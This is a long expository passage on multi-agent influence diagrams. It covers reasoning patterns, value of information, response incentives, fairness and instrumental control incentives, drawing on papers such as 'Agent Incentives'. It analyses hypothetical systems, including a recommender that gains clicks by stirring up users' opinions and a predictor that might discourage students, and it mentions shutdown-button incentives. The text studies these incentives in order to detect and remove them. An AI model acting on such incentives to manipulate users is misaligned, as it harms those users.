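The graph can contain the pattern even when the actual numbers give the owner no reason to prefer either choice. Suppose the painting has a 50 percent chance of being genuine, and the bidder values a genuine painting at 100 and a fake at nothing. If the bidder always offers the expected value, the owner receives 50 without an examination. With one, the owner receives either 100 or nothing, which is also 50 on average. Now suppose a shop will pay 30 for the painting even if it is a fake. The graph is the same, but the owner does better by letting the expert examine the painting.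 The owner still receives 50 without an examination, but receives either 100 or 30 with one, which averages 65.

As with requisite observations, the graph can rule out a reason to care about a decision, but it can't prove that there is one.

People may not follow well-distinguishing strategies. Dimitrios Antos and Avi Pfeffer point out in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2008) that people may pay attention to signals that don't affect their utility. If Bob is superstitious about scarves, an explanation of Alice's choice of scarf has to include his superstition, but a search for the four patterns won't find it.

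### Removing decisions that don't matter

Antos and Pfeffer turned the theory into an algorithm that simplifies a game before anyone tries to solve it. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Assume that every agent cares about every decision.
2. Look for the four patterns at each decision. If a decision shows none, replace it with a chance node that selects every action with equal probability, and delete the information links into it. Repeat this step until nothing changes, because removing one decision can break a pattern at another.
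3. Switch off all the remaining information links, then restore each one that could help the agent. A link can't help if the observation is d-separated from the agent's utilities, given the decision and the agent's other observations.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither step changes the diagram.

The algorithm can safely simplify a game by replacing a decision with a random choice if the agent would do equally well with any action. Antos and Pfeffer proved that every Nash equilibrium of the simplified game is also an equilibrium of the original if the agents whose decisions were replaced choose at random. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the algorithm checks the decisions.

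Antos and Pfeffer's example is a card game with three players. Player A sees a card, which is high, medium or low, and tells player B which it is, truthfully or not. B wins $10 for guessing the card correctly. A receives $10 if B guesses high, $5 if B guesses medium and $2 if B guesses low, whatever the card is. Player C also sees the card and wins $10 for correctly predicting B's guess. B hears A's statement and sees C's prediction before guessing. Antos and Pfeffer count 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 endings, or leaves, in a tree that covers the three players' choices.

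A's statement shows none of the four patterns:

- It affects A's winnings only through B's guess, so it has no direct effect.
- It doesn't change what B wins for any guess, so it isn't manipulation.
- The card matters to B, but A's payments don't depend on it, so there is no signalling.
- The statement doesn't control any other information that B receives about the card, so it doesn't reveal or deny anything.

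The algorithm therefore replaces A's statement with a random one and deletes the link from the card to A. In the third step, it finds that C can ignore the card, because C wins by matching B's guess and B no longer learns anything about the card. B can then ignore both A's statement and C's prediction. This leaves two games with nine leaves each. In one, B guesses the card without any information, and in the other, C predicts B's guess. If there were ten players like C, the original tree would have 3¹², or 531,441, leaves, while the simplified games would have 99 in total.

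The simplified diagram is enough for choosing a move, but not for explaining why B ignores A. That explanation needs A's payments, which show that A wants B to guess high whatever the card is. This is B's reason for not believing A, and it is also why the algorithm deletes the link.

### What happens when everyone ignores a signal

Two agents may each have to watch a signal only because the other might use it, so the algorithm switches off all the information links before restoring any. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) illustrates this with a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star, who wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which restaurant has the prettier sign. The sign doesn't affect either one's utility, but neither can safely ignore it while the other might use it. An algorithm that removes links one at a time would therefore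 keep both agents' links to the sign. But if neither agent uses the sign, neither can gain by starting to use it, so it is safe to remove both links together.

Milch and Koller apply the same idea to a version of the road game in which each owner sees every building to the north. An owner in the tenth row could observe more than a billion combinations of buildings and land quality. Their algorithm keeps only what the owner knows about their own land and the two buildings immediately to the north, which leaves 27 combinations.

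This kind of pruning can also remove good solutions. Milch and Koller found that agents may use irrelevant information to coordinate, and that in some games every agent would prefer an equilibrium that the pruning eliminates. For example, suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge with a traffic light at the same time. The colour of the light doesn't affect the bridge or what either driver wants. If neither driver used the light, neither would gain by starting to use it, so the algorithm would remove the links from the light to both drivers' decisions. But the drivers could have used the light to take turns. Without it, one might always have to wait for the other, or both might choose at random and sometimes crash.

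"I stopped because the light was red" is a complete explanation to anyone who knows that drivers obey traffic lights, but the simplified diagram has no link that could support it. A variable can therefore be essential for explaining what people do even if it isn't needed to find an equilibrium. To decide whether to keep the variable, we need to know which equilibrium people are following, which the graph doesn't show.

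### An employer and a worker

The algorithm can list all the patterns in a game instead of stopping at the first one it finds. Antos and Pfeffer tried this on a game between an employer and a worker, or in economic terms, a principal and an agent. In each of two stages, the employer offers a price for a task and the worker chooses between high and low effort. The worker is either a good type, who prefers high effort, or a bad type, who prefers low effort, but the employer can't see which. The result of the first task changes the worker's reputation, which the employer considers before making the second offer.

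The table lists the patterns that the algorithm found. The last column gives the interpretations, which Antos and Pfeffer wrote themselves.

| Decision | Pattern | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Both prices and both effort levels | Direct effect | Changes the decision-maker's own payoff |
| Both prices | Manipulation | A higher price makes high effort more attractive to the worker |
| First effort level | Manipulation | Good work in the first stage brings a better offer in the second, even for a bad type |
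| First effort level | Signalling | A good type can show the employer that they are good |
| First price | Signalling | The offer tells the worker about their current reputation |
| First price | Revealing information | A moderate offer tests the worker, and the employer can use the result in the second stage |

The first price can signal to a worker what their reputation is. A worker with a low reputation may think high effort is pointless because the employer will expect poor work next time anyway, while one with a high reputation may feel safe enough to relax. Effort is most likely to change a medium reputation, so an employer wants a worker with a medium reputation to know that it is medium.

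A very high price might persuade both types to work hard, and then the employer would get good work but learn nothing about the worker. To test the worker, the employer has to offer a more moderate price and risk poor work in the first stage, in return for making a better-informed offer in the second.

The list shows that a moderate first offer might be a test, an attempt to save money or a message about reputation. It doesn't show which of these mattered most because the algorithm, as Antos and Pfeffer acknowledge, doesn't measure how much utility each pattern contributes. An explanation that repeated the list would include reasons that made almost no difference to the choice.

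### Giving people advice based on the patterns

Antos and Pfeffer added numbers to the patterns in a later experiment, described in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009). They wanted to help people make their own decisions, partly because an earlier study had found that players were reluctant to follow recommended equilibrium moves.

The experiment used a computer game similar to the one about the employer and the worker. The worker starts in one corner of a board of 25 coloured squares, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. The worker gives up a chip of the same colour to move onto a square. Both players receive five random chips, and each sees only their own. The employer can give some chips to the worker, who then moves. Half of the workers are "goal-lovers", who earn points for getting close to the goal, and the rest are "chip-lovers",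 who earn points for keeping chips. The employer doesn't know which type the worker is. After each round there is a 90 percent chance of another with the same two players, so a game lasts ten rounds on average.

The employer earns 50 points for each chip kept and 65 for each step the worker takes towards the goal. Giving away two chips means losing 100 points, which is worthwhile within the round only if it brings the worker at least two steps closer. A gift may also help the employer later, because the employer learns something about the worker's type from the worker's response.

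Antos and Pfeffer ran their algorithm on the first four rounds and used the patterns to write the advice. When an employer proposed a gift, the program gave three numbers:

- the cost of the chips,
- the points that the employer could expect from the worker's extra movement, and
- the points that the employer could expect in the next round from knowing more about the worker's type.

A worker who proposed a move saw the points for that move and how changing the employer's beliefs was expected to affect the next round. The program didn't recommend an action, so players had to weigh the numbers themselves.

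To calculate these numbers, the program had to predict how the other player would behave. Antos and Pfeffer assumed that players think only about the current round and usually, but not always, choose the action with the most points. If an action a is worth π(a), the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / (sum of exp(λπ(a′)) over all available actions a′)

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the best action becomes more likely. Antos and Pfeffer set λ to 0.5 because this matched people's behaviour in a trial run. Without any randomness, a chip-lover who thought only about the current round would never move, so the program would have treated a single step as proof that the worker was a goal-lover.

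Eighteen people took part, and half of them could ask for advice. They changed partners and roles between games and earned money according to their scores. To compare scores across roles, Antos and Pfeffer divided each person's points by the average for the role. The group with advice scored 1.19 and the group without it scored 0.87, a 37 percent difference that was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

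The points for each role show where the advice helped:

| Player | Opponent | Employer | Goal-lover | Chip-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With advice | With advice | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
| With advice | Without advice | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| Without advice | With advice | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| Without advice | Without advice | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Employers earned about twice as many points with advice as without it when they faced workers who had no advice, but advice made no difference when the workers had it too. Chip-lovers gained 20 or 30 points from advice. Goal-lovers didn't benefit, and when they faced an employer with advice, they averaged 20.5 points with advice and 140 without it. These averages come from few people, so the differences between roles may be partly due to chance. Antos and Pfeffer found no general increase in the players' total points.

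Unlike the course-advising study, this experiment measured whether people made better decisions, but it doesn't show that the patterns were responsible. The program also calculated the probability that the worker was a goal-lover, which is hard to do in one's head, and that figure alone may have helped employers. To separate the effect of the patterns from that of the probability, Antos and Pfeffer would have needed a third group that received the probability without the arguments. They kept the display simple and gave everyone the same two-minute limit, so extra time can't explain the result. They also describe the groups inconsistently. In the introduction, they compare people who used the advice with everyone else, but in the results, they compare people who had access to it with people who didn't.

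### When the players disagree about the game

An ordinary MAID describes a single game that all the players understand in the same way. But a player may misunderstand the game or be wrong about how another player thinks. Gal and Pfeffer, in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, represent these situations with a network of MAIDs, each of which is a mental model that some agent may be using. The network also includes the probabilities that the agents assign to one another's models. The models can refer to each other in a circle, as when Alice's decision depends on what she thinks Bob believes about her.

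In an example from baseball, Alice manages the batting team and can tell a runner to steal a base, which means running for it during the pitch. Bob manages the pitching team and can order a pitch-out, a throw that makes it easier to catch the runner but has a drawback. Experts have publicly advised Alice to steal and Bob to order a pitch-out. Each manager believes the other has a 70 percent chance of following the experts and a 30 percent chance of ignoring them and choosing the best response to his or her own beliefs.

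We can use invented numbers to see why these beliefs matter. A pitch-out is worth 80 points more to Bob than a normal pitch if the runner tries to steal and 20 points less if the runner stays, so he should order one if the chance of a steal is above 20 percent. Stealing gains Alice 30 points against a normal pitch and loses her 30 against a pitch-out, so she should steal only if the chance of a pitch-out is below 50 percent. In the game's Nash equilibrium, Alice steals 20 percent of the time and Bob orders a pitch-out 50 percent of the time.

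Given their beliefs about the experts, each manager has one best choice. Bob thinks a steal is at least 70 percent likely, so he should order a pitch-out. Alice thinks a pitch-out is at least 70 percent likely, so she should keep her runner where he is. If both ignore the experts and act on these beliefs, Bob wastes a pitch-out on a runner who never moves. To explain his choice, we have to include his belief that Alice would probably follow the experts, even though she didn't. A diagram of only the true situation would make his choice look like a mistake in reasoning.

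Gal and Pfeffer also distinguish between an agent's best policy and what the agent actually does, so their networks can represent a manager who knows the best move but gives in to pressure from the experts. Any such network can be converted into one equivalent MAID, but the network makes it easier to see who believes what. To test the approach, they built a rock-paper-scissors program that models its opponent's beliefs. It beat the top programs from a competition without prior information about their strategies.

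In *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, Antos and Pfeffer (2011) extend the four patterns to games in which players have private information or disagree about the situation. They describe an intelligence agency whose members collect information and pass it to their superiors. Either exactly two members are secretly working against the agency or none are. Antos and Pfeffer suggest looking first at the members whose decisions show manipulation, signalling, or revealing and denying, because these members can influence other people's decisions. The patterns also identify which information each of them might falsify. The analysis doesn't require exact utilities, which an investigator would rarely know. It shows who could benefit from misleading the agency, but not who has done so.

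*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) provides open-source software for analyzing MAIDs and computing their equilibria. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends MAIDs to causal games.

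## Which information a decision depends on

Removing information links can make a game easier to solve. Decision analysts have also long added links to work out what a piece of information is worth to a client. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 1999) describes the method. The analyst solves an influence diagram, adds a link so the client sees some uncertain variable before choosing, and solves the diagram again. The gain in expected utility is the value of information. It can't be negative, because the client can ignore what they learn. For an oil company deciding whether to drill, this value is an upper limit on what a survey is worth.

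In 2019, Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams instead to predict what a machine learning system would do once it had learned to maximize an objective. If an observation improves the best attainable result, a well-trained system will probably use it. If the system can't observe a variable that would improve the result, it may infer that variable from other inputs or find a way to observe it directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. *Agent Incentives* turned this idea into definitions and tests. These suit trained systems because developers usually know the objective and the inputs, even if they can't tell how the finished system reaches its answers.

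### What an observation is worth

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a program that predicts the grades of university applicants. Its inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grade. Gender affects none of these, and race is not an input.

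We can calculate what each variable is worth using some invented numbers. Half of the applicants belong to group 1 and half to group 2. There are two high schools, East and West. 70 percent of group 1 went to East, and 70 percent of group 2 went to West. At university, 80 percent of the students from East get a high grade, and 80 percent of those from West get a low one. Men and women do equally well.

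The best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone from East and a low grade for everyone from West, which is right 80 percent of the time. Without the school, the program could only guess and would be right half the time. In general, the value of information for a variable X is

value of X = V*(with a link from X to the decision) − V*(without that link)

where V* is the best attainable expected utility. The school is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it is a material observation. Gender is worth nothing.

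The same formula applies to variables that the program doesn't observe, as long as its decision doesn't affect them. Race has a value of zero here, because 80 percent of East students of each race get a high grade. The grade would have a value of 0.2, because a program that observed the grade before deciding would always be right.

The d-separation test partly determines which information a decision depends on, and it requires no percentages. An observation is requisite if, given the decision and all the other observations, at least one path stays open between it and a utility that the decision can affect.

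In the grade predictor, an open path runs from the school through education and the grade to accuracy, so the school is requisite. Every path from race to accuracy passes through the school, which is already an input to the program. Gender affects only the prediction, and conditioning on the prediction and the school blocks every path from gender to accuracy. Neither race nor gender is therefore requisite.

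This also shrinks the search for a good policy, which was the original reason for the test. A program with two inputs of two values each has 16 possible rules for giving one of two answers, but only four once we drop gender.

### Why half of the proof is hard

The test has to be proved sound and complete. It is sound if an observation it rules out never has value, whatever the probabilities are, and complete if any observation it keeps has value for at least some probabilities. If both hold, no other sound test that uses only the graph can rule out more.

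Soundness follows from d-separation. Suppose the graph rules out gender. Then, given the program's other observations and its prediction, gender carries no further information about accuracy. We can therefore change any optimal policy to treat every applicant as a woman. The changed policy performs just as well and never uses gender, so the program can do equally well without the link.

Completeness doesn't follow from d-separation in the same way. An open path means that the utility can depend on the observation, but not that the observation is useful. Suppose a commuter can take either of two buses and learns that all fares are half price today. The discount affects how well off the commuter will be, but knowing about it doesn't help with the choice because it lowers both fares equally. Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof from 1999 treated dependence as sufficient, and *Agent Incentives*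 points out the gap. Nielsen and Jensen's test also counted the observation itself among the variables that the agent already knows. Taken literally, the test would rule out the high school, because the school would block its own path to the grade.

To prove completeness, we have to show that every graph with an open path can be given probabilities that make the observation valuable. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) reviews how to do this for a single decision. In the simplest case, the result of a coin toss travels along the open path to both the observation and the utility, and the agent earns 1 for naming it correctly. The agent always earns 1 with the observation and averages 0.5 without it.

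If the path contains a collider, the construction uses two observations that are informative only together. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and a lamp lights up if they land on different sides. The agent sees the first coin and the lamp, and earns 1 for correctly naming the side the second coin landed on. Neither the first coin nor the lamp alone gives any information about the second coin, but together they determine it. Seeing the first coin therefore raises the agent's expected reward by 0.5, even though the two coins are unrelated. An explanation that included only variables correlated with the outcome would leave the first coin out.

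*Agent Incentives* presents the first correct proof of completeness for a single decision. Two other groups, both including Elias Bareinboim, found the result independently in 2020.

### Causes that the agent never sees

A material observation can improve a decision, and it can also change which decision the agent makes. The value of information extends the idea of improving a decision to variables that the agent doesn't observe. *Agent Incentives* extends the idea of changing a decision to these variables by defining response incentives. A policy responds to a variable if intervening on that variable would change the decision in some circumstances, with the policy and the noise held fixed. There is a response incentive on the variable if every optimal policy responds to it.

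To test graphically whether a variable can have a response incentive, we first delete the information links from all observations that aren't requisite, which gives the minimal reduction of the graph. We then look for a path of arrows from the variable to the decision. If there is no path, no choice of equations can produce a response incentive, because at least one optimal policy uses only the requisite observations and the variable can't affect any of them. If there is a path, some choice of equations produces a response incentive.

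In the grade predictor, the link from gender disappears, but the path from race to school to prediction remains. The incentive is real with the numbers in this example, because the only optimal policy bases its prediction on the school. If a student had belonged to the other racial group and therefore gone to the other school, the prediction would have been different.

The percentages don't determine how many students this applies to. It applies to at least 40 percent, because 70 percent of group 1 went to East, compared with 30 percent of group 2. It could apply to all students, depending on the equations behind the percentages. The recommender's dice raised the same problem, since ordinary records don't show what would have happened to each person otherwise. But whatever the equations are, the predictor responds to race for some students.

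The table compares the program with a version that can't see the school.

| Variable | Value of information, school visible | Response incentive, school visible | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 | No |
| Race | 0 | Yes | 0.12 | No |
| Gender | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| Actual grade | 0.20 | No | 0.50 | No |

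The 0.12 comes from using race in place of the school. A student's grade matches their group's typical grade if the student went to the group's usual school and got the usual grade there, or went to the other school and got the less common grade there. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is 0.12 higher than the 0.5 from guessing.

The inputs that an agent uses therefore differ from the causes that it responds to. The explanation "We predicted a low grade because you went to West" includes the only input that mattered, but it leaves out race. Race still affected the prediction, even though the program never received it as an input and it would not have been useful once the school was given.

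Conversely, a variable can have a positive value of information but no response incentive. In one of Everitt and colleagues' variations on the calorie program, exercise leaves people with dirty gym clothes. The clothes have a positive value of information because people don't always wear the tracker at the gym, so observing the clothes would help the program. But they have no response incentive, because the program can't observe them, and dirtying them in some other way wouldn't change its recommendation.

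The direction of an arrow can also affect a response incentive without affecting the value of information. Reversing the arrow between race and school would leave every value of information unchanged but remove the response incentive on race, just as reversing the calorie diagram removed the response to activity.

Testing observations one at a time can miss what a decision depends on when two observations carry the same information. Suppose the school's name appears on both the application form and the transcript, and the program reads both. Neither document is material, because the program would do equally well without it. Neither has a response incentive either, since one optimal policy reads only the form and another reads only the transcript. A list of material observations would therefore be empty, even though the school determines every prediction. The school has a response incentive,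 because every optimal policy depends on it through one document or the other. The explanation should therefore name the school, the common cause of the two inputs.

### When a response is unfair

Many people would object to a program that gives a student a different prediction because of race, even indirectly. Matt Kusner and colleagues made this objection precise in 2017 with a definition of counterfactual fairness. A policy is counterfactually fair if, for every person, the chances of each decision would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different:

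P(D = d had A been a′ | what the agent observed, A = a) = P(D = d | what the agent observed, A = a)

Here D is the decision, A is the attribute, and a and a′ are any two of its values.

*Agent Incentives* proves that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. An earlier test by Kusner and colleagues checks for any path of arrows from the attribute to the decision, which shows only whether unfairness is possible. In the grade predictor, unfairness is possible for both gender and race. Every optimal program responds to race, but an optimal program need not treat men and women differently.

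The predictions also exaggerate the difference between the groups. The program predicts a high grade for 70 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 2, although 62 percent and 38 percent actually get one.

*Agent Incentives* recommends hiding the school from the program, which cuts the path from race. With the invented numbers, this lowers accuracy from 80 percent to 50 percent, so the program is fair but useless. It may not even be fair if gender is still an input, because every rule is now equally accurate, including one that predicts high grades for all men and low grades for all women. Gender has no response incentive because other optimal policies ignore it, but the objective does not prevent training from producing a rule that uses it.

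Hiding the school also makes race valuable to the program. If the program later received postcodes that revealed race, it could use them to raise its accuracy to 62 percent. *Agent Incentives* suggests checking for value of information to catch such problems early.

Even when we know that a decision responds to an attribute, we may need to know why. Everitt and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male applicants than female applicants because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both use applicants' choice of department in admissions. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students. The other secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and uses the choice of department as a sign of gender.

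At both universities, an applicant's gender affects admission through their choice of department. Knowing an applicant's gender would not help the first university, because it already knows the department. But it could help the second, whose objective depends directly on gender. Everitt and colleagues suggest that only the second university may be guilty of treating people differently because of gender.

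The grade predictor would meet this standard, because knowing a student's race would not improve its predictions once the school is known, but it fails counterfactual fairness. The first standard tests whether a decision-maker is using its inputs to infer someone's race, while counterfactual fairness tests whether that person's race made a difference to the decision. A student who wants to know why they got a low prediction needs the results of both tests.

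Developers sometimes want an AI system to respond to a variable. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a shutdown button. If the test finds no response incentive on the button, at least one optimal policy doesn't depend on whether someone presses it.

### Agents that make several decisions

Shachter's method finds the requisite observations for each decision in a series, starting with the last decision and working backwards. Once it has found them for one decision, it replaces that decision with a chance node that depends only on those observations, then moves to the decision before. In one of his examples, an agent makes three decisions and has five earlier observations and choices to draw on when it makes the last. Only one of the five is requisite, so an explanation of the last decision can leave out the other four.

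We need to repeat the test after each deletion, because removing one link can make another useless. Suppose a nurse listens to a patient's symptoms and writes a note for the doctor, who also has a scan that settles the diagnosis. The scan makes the note useless to the doctor, so we can delete the link from the note to the doctor's decision. The note then has no effect on the patient's treatment, so nothing the nurse hears can improve the outcome, and we can also delete the link from the symptoms to the note.

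Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) were the first to prove, in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, that this repeated test is complete for more than one decision. In a soluble diagram, the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always find its best rule for a later decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. We can check this on the graph by using Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance to confirm that no decision relies on an earlier one. The condition always holds for an agent that remembers all its past observations and choices. It also holds for some agents with poorer memories, if what they have forgotten no longer matters.

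For a soluble diagram, we delete nonrequisite links one at a time until none remain. The order doesn't affect the result. A chance variable with a link to a decision is valuable to that decision for some choice of probabilities if and only if the link survives.

The coin construction is not enough to prove this, because a later decision can use the information instead of an earlier one. Suppose an agent can see a coin before each of two choices and earns a reward of 1 if the second choice matches the coin. It can ignore the coin when making the first choice and look at it when making the second, so seeing the coin before the first choice does not increase its reward.

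Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this by making the second choice depend on what the agent does with the first. Their construction works like a card game in which two cards, numbered 0 and 1, lie face down, and each is equally likely to be red or black. The coin also shows 0 or 1. The agent first turns over one card, then names a number and a colour. It earns one point if the card with that number has that colour, and another if the number matches the coin.

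An agent that sees the coin from the start turns over the matching card and always earns two points. If it doesn't see the coin until the second choice, it turns over the wrong card half the time. When that happens, it does best by naming the matching card and guessing its colour, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its overall average is therefore 1.75 points, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25 points. With more decisions, the proof needs more such tests, each of which makes the agent use a later choice to pass on the result of an earlier one.

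Van Merwijk and colleagues apply their test to a model in which a person suggests an action to an AI system at each step and the system then makes its own choice. The test keeps the links from the suggestions, so a suggestion can be valuable to the system as information about what the person wants. They also added the test to PyCID, an open-source program for analysing influence diagrams.

The result doesn't cover the memory of past choices. Suppose a driver can always park on the first level of a car park. The graph would keep the link from her first decision, where to park, to her second, where to look for the car, since where she parked affects where she should look. But remembering where she parked has no value if she always makes the same choice. The memory becomes valuable when she has to park wherever there is a space, because her choice then varies.

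### Agents that forget

In an insoluble diagram, the agent may have to interpret its own past actions. Suppose a man hears in the morning whether the guest he is meeting that evening will arrive by train or by bus, and ties a knot in his handkerchief if it is the train. By the evening, he has forgotten the message but can feel the knot. The knot doesn't affect the guest, and it means "train" only because of the rule he followed that morning. If the train and the bus are equally likely, he goes to the right place every time with the handkerchief and half the time without it. To explain why he went to the railway station, we have to mention the knot, the message and the rule that connects them.

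Lee and Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that also covers such cases and can rule out more observations than the earlier ones, but no one had shown that it was complete. Carey and colleagues proved part of what is missing. They show that every observation in a graph, including the memory of a past choice, is valuable for some probabilities if three conditions hold throughout:

- Each decision can affect the outcome.
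- Each observation is connected to the outcome, given the decision and its other observations.
- The rule behind each decision stays connected to the outcome, even given all the agent's other observations and choices and anything that follows from them.

When the third condition fails, an observation may still be valuable, but the usual constructions may not prove it. To prove that an observation is valuable, we have to construct a situation in which the agent can't get the same information another way. An agent that forgets can sometimes still get it by encoding it in earlier actions. Carey and colleagues describe a graph in which the agent encodes the missing observation in two of its choices and later combines them to recover it. They leave open whether the 2020 test is complete.

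The same trick could defeat an attempt to make a decision fair. Suppose a recruiter sees applicants' schools on Monday, when sorting applications into two trays, but not on Friday, when choosing whom to interview. If the recruiter puts East applicants in one tray and West applicants in the other, the recruiter can tell each applicant's school from the tray on Friday. An explanation that listed only what the recruiter could see on Friday would include the tray but leave out the school.

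### What may matter and what does

All these graphical tests show what could matter for some choice of probabilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can therefore overestimate an agent's incentives. But they cite Christopher Meek, who showed that if a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent for almost all choices of probabilities, and suggest that his result could probably be extended to incentives.

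This seems too optimistic for agents that choose from a short list of actions. Suppose 95 percent of East students and 85 percent of West students get high grades. The best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone, whether or not the program knows the school. The school is requisite but has no value, and the response incentive on race disappears. The same is true whenever most students from both schools get high grades, so this isn't a rare coincidence. The test that the medical expert asked about in Elvira was similar, since even a positive result left the chance of disease too low to justify treatment. Meek's result is a better guide when an agent can make small adjustments. If the program had to estimate each student's chance of a high grade and were penalized for squared error, it would answer 95 percent for East and 85 percent for West, and the school would matter again.

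The graph also does not show how strong an incentive is, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. In the original example, suppose only 51 percent of each group went to its usual school instead of 70 percent. The graph would be the same, and there would still be a response incentive on race, but race might change the prediction for as few as 2 percent of students. Someone deciding whether race belongs in an explanation would want to distinguish these two cases, which requires the probabilities and sometimes the equations.

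The definitions describe optimal policies, but people usually want an explanation of the system they are using. Everitt and colleagues admit that perfect rationality is almost always unrealistic, but argue that it shows what increasingly capable agents tend towards. A real grade predictor might use gender only because men happened to do better in its training sample. Gender would then belong in the explanation of its predictions, even though the graph rules it out for an optimal predictor.

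## Which effects an agent acts to bring about

The grade predictor responds to race, but it doesn't act to change anyone's race. To explain which effects an agent acted to bring about, we first identify what its action can change, then separate the effects that gave it a reason to act from the side effects.

### Variables worth controlling

Decision analysts measure what it is worth to control a variable in much the same way as what it is worth to observe one. They suppose that the agent can choose the rule that determines some variable X as well as its own action:

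value of control of X = V*(the agent also chooses the rule for X) − V*(it chooses only its action)

As before, V* is the best attainable expected utility. *Agent Incentives* gives a graphical test for whether controlling X can be valuable. We take the minimal reduction of the graph, as for response incentives, and look for a directed path from X to a utility. If there is one, controlling X is valuable for some choice of equations; otherwise, it has no value for any choice.

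In the recommender example, suppose half of the users are excitable and half are steady. The recommender shows political posts to the excitable users and plain posts to the steady ones, and averages (0.44 + 0.33)/2 = 0.385 clicks. If it could make every user excitable, it would average 0.44, so controlling the users' type is worth 0.055 clicks. But the recommender can't change anyone's type, so it can't have shown anyone a post in order to make them excitable.

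Early work on incentives from 2019 treated a positive value of control as an incentive. Carey and colleagues object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its moves could cause this. The value of control can still help a designer predict what a system would do with new abilities, but it is too broad to explain what the system has already done.

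### Effects that pass through a variable

An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent's action can change the variable. To test for one, we suppose that the agent follows an optimal policy, but that X alone takes the value it would have had after some other action d. There is an incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, we can find an action d and a set of observations for which this changes the expected utility:

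E[U, with X as it would be after d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

The left side is a nested counterfactual of the kind we calculated for the recommender. For excitable users, the only optimal policy is to show the political post, and holding opinion at the level it would have under the plain post lowers clicks from 0.44 to 0.24. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It has none on the user's type, because the type is the same whichever post it shows.

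The graphical test is simpler than the one for observations. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. If the decision has no path to X, X takes the same value after every action. If X has no path to a utility, changing X does not affect the agent's utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

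In the grade predictor, no arrow leads from the prediction to the student's education or grade, so the predictor has no such incentive on either. This would change if students saw their predictions and some who were predicted low grades stopped studying. A path would then lead from the prediction through effort and grade to accuracy, and the predictor might become more accurate by discouraging students.

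### Rewarding predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* suggests removing the recommender's incentive to influence the user's opinion by changing its objective. The designers would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The post may still change the user's opinion, but no path leads from the changed opinion to the reward.

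Suppose excitable users are calm before they see a post. A model of how calm users respond would predict 0.3 clicks for the plain post and 0.2 for the political post, so the recommender would show the plain post. Actual clicks would fall from 0.44 to 0.33 because the recommender would no longer gain clicks by stirring users up.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. *Agent Incentives* considers a series of posts where earlier ones can change how users respond to later ones, and suggests training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if offered by itself. That wouldn't be enough in our example, because a single post can stir a user before they decide whether to click. In records of single posts, the plain post would still get 0.33 clicks and the political one 0.44, so the recommender would go back to political posts.

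The graph would still have no path from this user's opinion to the reward, so the test would find no incentive to change it. But political posts score well because they stirred the users in the records, so an explanation of the recommender's choice would have to include those earlier users' opinions.

### Intentions and side effects

An incentive concerns what every optimal policy has in common, but people who ask why an agent acted usually want to know its intention, which depends on the policy the agent actually followed.

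*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) uses influence diagrams to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects. It defines an intention as a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change the optimal policy, together with the values the agent foresees for those nodes.

The main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander throws a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one man. The bystander has no reason to throw the switch if we remove the five people from the diagram, but still throws it if we remove the man. Saving the five was therefore the intention, and the man's death was a side effect.

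In another version, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Here the bystander intends the trolley to hit him, because the plan would fail if it missed him. By this definition, the bystander still doesn't intend to kill him, because the plan would work just as well if he survived.

To test their model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people 11 versions of the side-track story, with different numbers of strangers, or the bystander's brother, on each track. The participants judged whether the bystander had thrown the switch to kill the people on the side track, whether he had thrown it to save those on the main track, and whether the act was permissible. The model's predictions closely matched the average answers, with a correlation of 0.97.

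This is only indirect evidence for the definition. The model had five adjustable parameters, although a version with three did almost as well. All 11 stories used the same track layout, so the experiment was more a test of how people infer what someone values than of how they separate means from side effects. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible when it sends the trolley onto the loop than when it sends it onto the side track.

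*Agent Incentives* notes that this concept is narrower than an instrumental control incentive because it includes only the nodes that determine the agent's choice. It adds that the definition isn't fully formal and may not work for every diagram. For example, it isn't obvious how the remaining variables should behave after we remove one from the middle of a path.

### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

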